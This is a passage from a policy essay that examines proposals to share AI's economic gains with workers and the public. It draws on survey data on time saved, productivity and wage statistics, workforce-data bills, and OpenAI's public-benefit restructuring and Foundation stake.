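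The increase in output from AI is roughly the share of workers using it, times the share of hours each saves, times the share of saved time that goes into useful work. Surveys can estimate the first two. The third is mostly unknown, and *The Economist's AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some data are based on the assumption that it is 100%.

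The assumed 40% and 5% are close to reality. In March 2026, 55% of US workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Of those, 70% had used it in the previous week, or 38.5% of all workers. The bureau asked these recent users how many more hours they would have needed without AI. It published the answers only as ranges, so the calculation below uses a plausible value for each range.

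| Time saved in the past week | Share of recent users | Assumed hours | Average contribution (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one hour | 25% | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| One to two hours | 31% | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| Three to four hours | 15% | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| More than four hours | 15% | 5 | 0.75 |
| None | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| AI made the work longer | 3% | −1 | −0.03 |

The total is about 1.8 hours saved per recent user. Averaged over all workers, that is 0.7 hours (1.8 × 0.385), or 2% of a 35-hour week. The least certain entry is for people who saved more than four hours. If they saved eight hours on average, the result would be 2.5%.

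Another survey had nearly the same result. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share of all work hours saved rose from 1.6% in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later. Workers used AI during about 6% of their hours, so their reported savings come to roughly 20 minutes per hour of use.

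In both surveys, people had to imagine doing last week's work without AI, so if workers tend to exaggerate the savings, both estimates will be too high despite their agreement. The surveys are better evidence that the savings are growing than of their exact size.

### What has happened to productivity

Even if businesses had put all of that time to use, the effect would be hard to find in the national productivity figures, which vary widely from quarter to quarter. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded only 1.4% in the second quarter and 0.8% in the first. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew 2.1%, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches the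 average since 1947 and exceeds the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper mostly completed in June 2026, Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They expect large and lasting effects later. Alex Imas, an economist who keeps a running review of the research, reads the national data more optimistically. After a large upward revision to the data in early 2026, he changed his assessment and wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the figures were beginning to show gains from AI.

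Most company executives have not noticed productivity gains from AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They recruited the panels with central banks, and respondents' past reports of sales and employment have tracked national data well. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not changed productivity over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%.

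That is far below the 2% of hours that American workers say they save. Part of the gap arises because the survey was earlier, covered four countries and measured productivity as sales per employee. The survey may also have missed small gains, because executives chose between no impact, a change of less than 5% and a change of more than 5%, and someone whose firm had gained half a percent might well have chosen "no impact". But most likely, much of the saved time had not turned into sales.

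*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey of US executives by researchers at the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve Banks, and its results fit with this. It found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. The benefits came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. This matters for Lehane's proposal because a tracker that counted only hours saved would miss the gains at a firm that used AI to sell something new.

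Yotzov and colleagues found that executives at US firms expected AI to raise productivity by about 2.3% over the next three years, nearly ten times the gain they reported for the previous three. The forecast may be too low, given how fast the models are improving, but a 2.3% gain would still leave most of the gap to $147,000.

### What has happened to jobs and wages

The evidence on jobs is also mixed, and the clearest signs of an effect are among young workers. In 2025, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to compare workers in occupations with different exposure to AI. They estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to others, after accounting for shocks that hit a whole firm. Their *No Widespread Displacement*, published in August 2026, put the gap at 19% but did not find job losses across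 the economy as a whole.

It is less certain that AI caused the gap. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate subcommittee in July that the pattern looked more like slower hiring than layoffs. She said some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). British firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues likewise expected to make about two-thirds of their AI-related job cuts by hiring fewer people. Any system that counts only layoffs will therefore miss most of the change.

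There is less evidence on wages, which matter most for this proposal. The best study is from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They compared workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with others, before and after ChatGPT's release. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, similar to the American figures. Their earnings did not change measurably, and the researchers estimated that only 3–7% of the productivity gains reached workers' pay.

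The data end in 2024 and come from Denmark, where unions negotiate most pay in advance, so American employers might respond differently. American unions are weaker, but that would not obviously lead employers to raise pay more. Workers may also be benefiting in ways that pay records would not show, such as a less hurried day.

US national figures give no sign that workers are sharing in productivity gains, whatever the source of those gains. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity rose by 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while hourly compensation rose by 3.7% in dollars but fell by 0.1% after inflation. Workers received 52.8% of the value of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8%. AI probably explains little of this, because its measured effect on productivity is small.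 But the figures do support the complaint in Lehane's stump speech that the economy can grow while working people lose ground.

The gains and losses may also go to different people. Rinehart (2026) argued in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones who benefit from using it. Payments to workers who use AI productively would not help graduates who can't find a job.

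### The bills on workforce data

Senators had introduced several bills on AI and jobs by the time of the midterms. The bills differ mainly in who has to report. None would require AI companies to hand over the productivity data that Lehane describes.

The strictest proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108), which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in November 2025. Large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left empty. The department would publish the results. Counting unfilled positions is a strength, since slower hiring seems to be AI's main effect on jobs so far. The bill went to the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee.

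The AI Workforce PREPARE Act relies more on government statisticians. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in December 2025, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, supports it. According to Roll Call, it would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department, and track workers as they move between affected jobs. Companies could choose whether to share data on their use of AI, but employers making mass layoffs would have to disclose whether AI was a factor. Banks and Hickenlooper urged support for the bill at a subcommittee hearing on July 29, 2026.

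OpenAI endorsed a third bill, the Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476), under which participation would be voluntary. Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Mandatory reports also have a weakness, because they rely on employers to explain their own decisions. A company may cut jobs because of AI, weak sales and high interest rates at once. Some employers will keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity, and others will blame it because investors prefer innovation to falling demand. New York State added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025. Employers filed hundreds of notices over the next few months, and none of them named automation as a cause.

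Witnesses at the July hearing had more promising ideas. Palagashvili suggested linking businesses' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages, and adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. Officials could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that do not, without asking anyone to explain a layoff. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for standard definitions so that the comparisons would be meaningful. Data from AI companies would be most useful as an addition to this kind of system, because they could show how much a firm used AI and for what.

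Some policies do not need new data. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The government already publishes that rate every month. The bill would help people whether or not they had lost their jobs because of AI, but it would do little for young people who had never had a job.

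### Whether companies can report on themselves

Lehane writes that "we should push AI companies" to share data, but it is unclear who "we" refers to, since he works for one of those companies. OpenAI can publish data about its own products without outside pressure or an act of Congress, and it has already published some. The essay's wording is consistent with supporting a voluntary scheme, but that would let each company decide what to release, and companies with favorable data would be the most likely to take part.

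In a December 2025 report on business customers, OpenAI said users saved 40 to 60 minutes a day, based on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Over a five-day week, that is 3.3 to 5 hours, roughly two to three times the average for recent users in the Census data. Both figures could be accurate, because companies that pay for ChatGPT and agree to a survey are probably keener on AI than most. But a policymaker who applied OpenAI's figure to the whole workforce would badly overestimate the gains available to share with workers.

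There are also doubts about what OpenAI chooses to publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist on its research team who co-wrote the September 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations, left the company that month. *Wired* reported in December that he had written in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. Other sources told the magazine anonymously that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release work on AI's economic harms.

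OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's economists did rigorous work to help the public understand AI's effects, including disruption, and that OpenAI had widened the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist in 2024. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. He wrote that OpenAI was responsible for outcomes as well as research because it was releasing the technology, and that it should build solutions.

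Kwon's argument is reasonable for a company, but it is also a good reason not to make that company the source of official statistics. OpenAI benefits from evidence that its products save time and is hurt by evidence that they eliminate jobs. It can distort the record without falsifying anything, by publishing favorable studies faster than unfavorable ones. Publishing fixed measures on a fixed schedule would reduce this problem, as would letting outside economists or a statistical agency work with the underlying data under privacy rules.

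Government statistics can also come under pressure. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. This is a reason to have more than one source of data, so that no single company or official can withhold all of it.

### How workers could get a share

Lehane writes that "power users" of AI should share in the value they create, but he does not say how. If employers took him literally and paid people according to their AI use, the money would go mostly to those who already earn more. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 46% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree had used AI at work to interpret, translate or summarize information, compared with 16% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Among workers who used AI at work, 30% of men had used it every day in the previous week, compared with 17% of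 women. Employers would also have to monitor each employee's AI use, and employees would have a reason to use AI more even when it didn't help.

The amounts available are also small for now. If employers paid out the full value of the 2.2% of hours that AI saves, at workers' current wages, a household on the median income would gain at most about $1,800 a year. That household's income is about $63,000 short of $147,000.

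Collective bargaining is the most direct way to share gains, because a union can negotiate over the whole workforce's pay and how the employer introduces AI. In 2023, the union for Las Vegas hotel workers won a clause that pays workers $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. Bargaining can also protect workers who do not use AI themselves. But only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and Lehane does not propose making it easier to form one. Both sides would also have to agree on AI's effects, and their expectations differ. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while US employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

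Under profit-sharing, an employer pays workers a fixed proportion of its profits each year, by a formula set in advance, so no one has to work out which gains came from AI. But a productivity gain may never become profit. If competitors adopt the same tools, they may cut prices, and customers get the benefit. The cost of the AI is also deducted before profit is calculated.

For example, a firm might have 100 employees and a payroll of $8 million. AI frees 2% of their time, worth $160,000, and the firm puts half of that time to productive use, worth $80,000. Subscriptions at $20 a month per employee cost $24,000 a year. If the firm shares half of the remaining $56,000, each employee gets $280.

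Other proposals would share the gains through the government. Union leaders quoted in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) support taxing technology companies to finance a fund for workers. OpenAI has discussed a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labor. These policies could benefit people who don't work for the companies that gain from AI.

OpenAI's April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, also suggests sharing the gains with workers as time off. It recommends that governments encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour, four-day week without loss of pay, while keeping output and service at the same level. Employers could then make the shorter week permanent or let workers bank the hours as paid leave. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's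 vaguer earlier documents, though he was referring mainly to its ideas on auditing and incident reporting. He also pointed to lobbying by OpenAI executives through the super PAC Leading the Future.

A 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries through six-month trials of shorter workweeks without pay cuts. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved, relative to employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. However, the employers had volunteered and the results came from employees' own reports, so the study is much better evidence about well-being than about output. The organizations had also spent weeks before the trials cutting unnecessary meetings and other tasks, which did not require AI.

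AI alone does not yet save enough time to make a four-day week possible without losing output. Going from 40 hours to 32 would require workers to produce 25% more per hour. In early 2026, American workers reported time savings from AI equal to 2.2% of work hours, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. Some programmers and analysts may already save a full day, but a nurse or a cashier has to be present for the whole shift, and an employer who shortened it would need to hire more people.

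A pilot would test whether a workplace can produce as much in less time, which AI companies' logs cannot show. If it worked, workers who took their entire share of the gains as a day off would be better off, but they would be no closer to Lehane's income target of $147,000.

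## Public-benefit companies and public ownership of AI firms

Under Lehane's third proposal, frontier-model companies would help fund training, and the public might own about a third of them. This would pay Americans as owners, whereas profit-sharing and shorter workweeks help only people with jobs at companies that gain from AI. Lehane calls savings accounts for newborns and profits dedicated to retraining "good starts" toward paying Americans this way.

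He presents the public stake as a more serious idea than a billionaire's tax. His example is OpenAI, which has a "foundation that also governs the company".

This is probably the boldest of the six proposals, and it leaves out the most detail. Lehane does not say who would hold the public's shares, whether existing companies would have to convert, or whose stake would shrink as a result. OpenAI's structure leaves these questions open because the company's owner is a charity.

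### What the law asks of a public-benefit corporation

Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, has allowed public-benefit corporations since 2013. The charter of such a company must name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this structure.

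The duty to balance gives directors wide discretion. Under the statute, a director meets it by making a decision that is informed, free of personal conflicts, and that someone of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A company whose stated benefit is safe AI could therefore spend nothing on retraining and still comply. Its charter could require it to spend a fixed share of profits on retraining, say 2%, but that would produce no money until the company had profits, and stockholders could later vote to remove the requirement.

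Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so laid-off workers and customers have no claim under it. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on an exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's latest valuation, 2% of the company is worth $25 billion, so only a few of its largest holders could bring a case while it remains unlisted. Almost no such suits have reached Delaware's courts in more than a decade.

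The reporting requirements are also weak. The company must tell its stockholders at least every two years how it has promoted the benefit, but it does not have to tell anyone else or use an outside standard. Since 2020, a company has been able to give up the status with the approval of a simple majority of its voting shares. Musk's company xAI, which had a similar status in Nevada, dropped it in May 2024, and the public learned of this from CNBC more than a year later.

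Existing public-benefit structures mostly protect directors who want to spend money on a public purpose from stockholders who object, so these structures would not "ensure" that AI companies fund anything.

### How OpenAI came to have its structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which the nonprofit controlled. Investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their investment, at first 100 times, and any profit above that limit would have gone to the nonprofit.

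By 2024 OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure that would make it easier to raise money. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI abandoned the plan in May, and later that month its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the coalition of "serious misconceptions". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, says that she and her California colleague Rob Bonta prompted the change of plan, which preserved the nonprofit control that Lehane cites in his example of a foundation that "also governs the company".

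OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public-benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All shareholders now own ordinary stock, with no cap on returns.

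The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of extra shares grows with the price.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the Foundation can also remove them. While the Foundation holds this stock, the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors. These terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in return for the state's promise not to object.

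The two states' conditions go well beyond public-benefit law:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh stockholders' profits at all.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings.
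- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission every year.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its right to appoint directors.

California can take disputes over the agreement to a court in San Francisco. Jennings has a separate role as Delaware's attorney general, who under state law represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Both states have these powers because OpenAI started as a charity. A company without those origins would take on only the weak duties in the statute if it became a public-benefit corporation. Extending OpenAI's structure across the industry would therefore require writing its strongest parts into law.

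The conditions also have gaps. The Foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N stock, and the memorandum requires OpenAI to notify the state of a change of control, but not to get its permission. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors at the restructuring, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year one of those seven would serve only on the Foundation's board. The others have to judge, as directors of the charity, decisions they made as directors of the company. California's conditions address this conflict through annual training on the directors' duties.

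### Whether the Foundation owns 30%

Lehane credited OpenAI with "allocating about 30% of the business" to its foundation less than three months after the company had announced 26%. He may have rounded up, or he may have counted the warrant. A tax filing shows that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If the equity was 26% of the company, the company was worth about $539 billion, and the two holdings together came to 31% of that. However, the $26.8 billion is an estimate of what the warrant might be worth, and the Foundation may never receive those shares.

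The Foundation's actual percentage has probably fallen since then, because when a company raises money by issuing new shares, everyone who doesn't buy any ends up with a smaller percentage of the company. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion, including the new money. The new shares would make up about 14% of the company, so if the Foundation bought none of them, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%.

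*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covers a later and much smaller round. The table assumes that the Foundation bought no shares in either round, that OpenAI issued no other shares, and that both valuations include the money raised.

| | Value of OpenAI | New money | Foundation's share | Value of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring, October 2025 | $500 billion | – | 26% | $130 billion |
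| March 2026 round | $852 billion | $122 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| November 2026 round | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion | 22.1% | $276 billion |

Stock that OpenAI gives to employees would lower the percentages further. The Foundation owns a smaller fraction of the company than it did originally, but that fraction is worth more than twice as much. Dilution hurts an owner financially only when the company sells new shares too cheaply.

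Dilution would be a bigger problem for a law that promised the public a third. Microsoft's stake fell from about 32.5% to 27% because of funding rounds, according to The American Bazaar. A one-third public stake that shrank at the same rate would soon be under 28%. The law could require companies to issue free shares to the public in every round, but other investors would then bear more of the dilution and would pay less for their shares. Or it could let the percentage fall, and the public would own a full third only at first.

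### A charity, the public and control

Lehane's example combines three arrangements that can exist separately: a charity owns shares, the public owns shares, and a body has power over the company.

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity and must use its money for its mission, but no American has a claim to any of it, and voters cannot replace the directors who decide how to spend it. It made about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations in 2025. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That $1 billion is about 0.6% of the $167 billion in assets in the tax filing. US law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is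 legally a public charity.

The Foundation has good reasons for starting slowly. It had only about $14 million on hand at the beginning of 2025. Most of its wealth is still on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* points out, and a charity that has to sell shares to make grants needs time to sell them. The purposes of the grants matter more for Lehane's argument. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced an initial $25 billion commitment, with no deadline, for curing diseases and for technical work on making society resilient to AI. These may be excellent causes, but they are not the training and transition that Lehane wants AI companies to fund.

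Under public ownership, citizens would either hold shares themselves or have a vote over whoever managed the shares for them in a government body. Neither arrangement would necessarily give them influence over the company. In August 2025, for example, the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Control does not require ownership either. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets it block decisions such as moving the headquarters, although it owns none of the company's equity. The Foundation's Class N stock works much the same way. A single share with a veto is more useful than a third of the profits for stopping a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it does nothing to replace lost wages.

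### What a third would be worth

OpenAI was worth slightly less than $900 billion in the spring of 2026. A third of $900 billion is $300 billion, or about $880 for each of 340 million Americans. At the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a third would be about $1,225 each.

The public would receive that money only if the company paid dividends or the public's fund sold shares. OpenAI pays no dividends and is still losing money. If the fund sold all its shares, the sale would push down the price, and the public would no longer own any of the company.

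A fund could instead sell a small part of its holdings each year. If it distributed 4% of its value, each person would get about $49 a year and a family of four about $196. Alaska, which invests part of its oil revenue in a state fund, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. To pay every American that much at the same 4% rate, a national fund would need $8.5 trillion, which would mean owning a third of companies worth more than $25 trillion in total.

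These sums suggest that public ownership of OpenAI would add little to household incomes at the company's present value. The case for it as insurance is better. If AI eventually does most of the work that people now do for pay, wages would fall as a share of income, while the companies that own the AI would become far more valuable. If OpenAI's value rose tenfold, a one-third stake would be worth about $12,000 per person, before dilution. If AI disappointed investors, the stake would lose value, but fewer people would need it because they would still have their jobs. Noema similarly argues for spreading ownership on the grounds that, as machines create more of the wealth, it will go mostly to those who "own the robots".

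Public ownership has two weaknesses as insurance. The profits may go to companies that use AI or make its chips rather than those that develop frontier models. Share prices may also already reflect hopes of enormous profits, so a public that paid full price would gain only if AI did even better than investors expected.

### Ways to give the public a stake

Politicians and companies have suggested several ways to share AI's profits beyond the workplace. They differ most in who pays and who would vote any shares.

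| Route | Who pays | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|
| New corporate form (Lehane) | Investors and employees, whose stakes shrink | Not stated |
| Government equity stakes | Taxpayers | The government, within limits it negotiates |
| Newborn savings accounts | Taxpayers, families and donors | Managers of index funds |
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI) | Undecided | Not stated |
| Taxes on automated labor (OpenAI) | Companies that automate | No shares involved |
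| Tax on AI companies' stock (Senator Bernie Sanders) | Those companies' shareholders | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Contributions from AI companies (Senator Mark Kelly) | Leading AI companies | No shares involved |

A new corporate form would be easiest to apply to companies that do not exist yet, since their investors would know the terms before putting money in. To give the public a one-third stake, an existing company would have to issue one new share for every two already held, without receiving payment. If Congress ordered this, stockholders would argue in court that the government had taken their property without compensation. States, not Congress, also write most corporate law. One model for changing that is Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018, a failed bill that would have required very large companies to obtain a federal charter and let employees elect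 40% of their directors.

Altman proposed a more gradual method in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, which would go into a fund for all adult citizens. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax and the public kept them all, the public would own a third of the company after about 16 years. This proposal is much more specific than the January essay. It also applies to large companies in general, so it does not require a definition of an AI company.

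Government equity stakes have the most recent US precedents. The government paid about $8.9 billion for its stake in Intel, nearly all of it in grants it had already awarded or promised to the company. AI developers do not depend on such grants, so the government would have to buy their shares at the market price or demand them in exchange for something else, such as contracts, land or permits. Demanding shares in this way could become a form of extortion, and it would favor companies that were willing to give up shares.

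A tax law passed in July 2025 already gives every American citizen born from 2025 through 2028 a savings account with $1,000 invested in US stock index funds. The child generally cannot withdraw the money before turning 18. At about 3.6 million births a year, this costs roughly $3.6 billion annually. With returns of 7% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by age 18. The accounts give children a small share of the whole stock market, including companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, but these index funds cannot buy OpenAI's shares until the company lists them. The accounts also do not help today's adults who lose their jobs.

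OpenAI suggested two further routes in its April 2026 paper. The first is a public wealth fund, which would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no stocks. The fund could hold a diversified portfolio of long-term assets, which avoids the risk of relying on one company, and pay some of its returns directly to citizens. The most difficult question is where the initial money would come from, and the paper leaves that for policymakers and AI companies to work out together. A fund that borrowed to buy stocks would gain only if the stocks returned more than the interest on the loan. A fund that received free shares from AI companies would amount to Lehane's one-third stake.

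OpenAI described the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" on the accompanying web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Altman called the paper a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). In August OpenAI gave grants to 14 independent projects to test, challenge or develop the ideas, according to its announcement, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The proposed public wealth fund came up in talks with the Trump administration in early June, according to OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains*, but the technology site is weak evidence for that claim. No bill resulted from OpenAI's proposal.

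The second route is a tax related to automated labor, which the paper says governments could explore. It addresses the loss of payroll taxes when software replaces workers. An employee who earns $80,000 generates about $12,200 a year for Social Security and Medicare, counting both the worker's and the employer's share, and those programs lose that money if software replaces the employee. The company's higher profit may bring in more corporate tax, but that goes into the general budget. Economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US taxed labor income at more than 25% and income from software and equipment at only about 5%, which encourages companies to automate even when machines are no better than people.

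It is much less clear how to tax automated labor itself. A firm that uses AI to serve more customers with the same staff has not replaced anyone, and a new firm that never hires has no earlier payroll to compare against. Taxing all profits more heavily, or taxing wages less, would be simpler. OpenAI also suggested pairing the tax with credits for companies that keep and retrain workers, but it would be just as hard to tell which jobs a company would otherwise have cut.

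Sanders would go further than OpenAI with his proposed sovereign wealth fund for AI, financed by what OraCore describes as a 50% stock tax. If the tax took half of a company's shares, the public's stake in OpenAI would be worth about $1,840 per person. Fortune (2026) raises the questions of who would choose the companies, how the government would earn income from its shares, and what would happen if their prices fell. It adds that owning the shares would not by itself make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause, because lawmakers would still have to agree on how to spend the income.

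A policy roadmap from Senator Kelly's office describes a fund that would receive contributions from leading AI companies, without taking ownership in them, and strengthen things the companies rely on in the United States. This is closest to the first half of Lehane's proposal, in which companies help pay for training and transition. A levy of this kind can raise money immediately from a company that has revenue but no profit, and the government does not have to guess what the company will be worth in ten years. But the public would not share in any later rise in the company's value.

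### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that OpenAI's nonprofit controls the business the way it is supposed to. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition Eyes on OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

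Weissman's claim does not account for November 2023, when the nonprofit's board removed Altman. Employees threatened to leave, investors objected, and he was back within five days, while most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The episode showed that the board had the legal power to overrule management, but that using it had serious consequences. The 2025 rules clarify that power, especially on safety, but do not address the pressure from staff and investors, who now have more money at stake.

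Others object that the restructuring left the charity worse off. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit previously held most of the claims to OpenAI's future profits, along with valuable control rights, and received too little for them. On this view, Lehane's word "allocating" is backwards, because the charity gave up most of the business and kept about a quarter. The value of what it gave up depends on how likely one thinks enormous profits are. The old claim was worth little if OpenAI never earned enough to reach the investors' caps, but it could have been worth far more than a 26% stake if AI transforms the economy, which is the case in which Lehane wants the public to share in the returns.

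The warrant restores part of that claim. OpenAI also points out that independent financial advisers worked for the Foundation's board, and Delaware hired its own, Moelis & Company. According to California's agreement, the state relied on information from OpenAI when it accepted that the terms were fair. Outsiders can't settle the question of fairness without the advisers' full analyses.

Government ownership creates another conflict of interest. If a federal fund owned a third of OpenAI, a safety rule that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the fund about $42 billion. Officials might hesitate to adopt the rule, or might prefer rules that hurt OpenAI's competitors. Voters who received dividends might also oppose it.

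The usual reply is that the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax and still regulates companies. That is a good answer about the general incentive, but a tax applies to every profitable company, while a shareholding gives the government a reason to favor particular ones. A fund with a broad portfolio, no votes and managers independent of the regulators would reduce the problem. Norway's oil fund avoids much of it by investing only outside Norway, but an American fund could not do that and still give citizens a share of American AI.

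Finally, the proposal makes OpenAI look good while requiring little from it. Lehane does not say whether a charity's holding counts as public ownership. If it does, the Foundation's stake of about 22% already covers most of the one third, and the change would mainly affect OpenAI's competitors. If it does not, OpenAI would have to give the public a third on top of the Foundation's stake, which would shrink to about 15%.

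In his favor, few executives of leading AI companies have told politicians that the public should own a large part of them. The suggestion makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss plans like Sanders's as absurd, even if the company never meant to offer its own shares. A candidate could test how serious the suggestion was by asking whether OpenAI would support a bill requiring new shares for a public fund, and whether the Foundation's stake would count toward the total.

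### The lawsuits over OpenAI's structure

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, brought the main legal challenge. He accused Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

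Musk had earlier asked the judge to intervene, arguing that OpenAI might never get the attorneys general's approval, according to a court filing OpenAI made shortly before the trial (OpenAI, 2026). The judge refused, and both states had cleared the revised structure by the time the trial began in Oakland in spring 2026.

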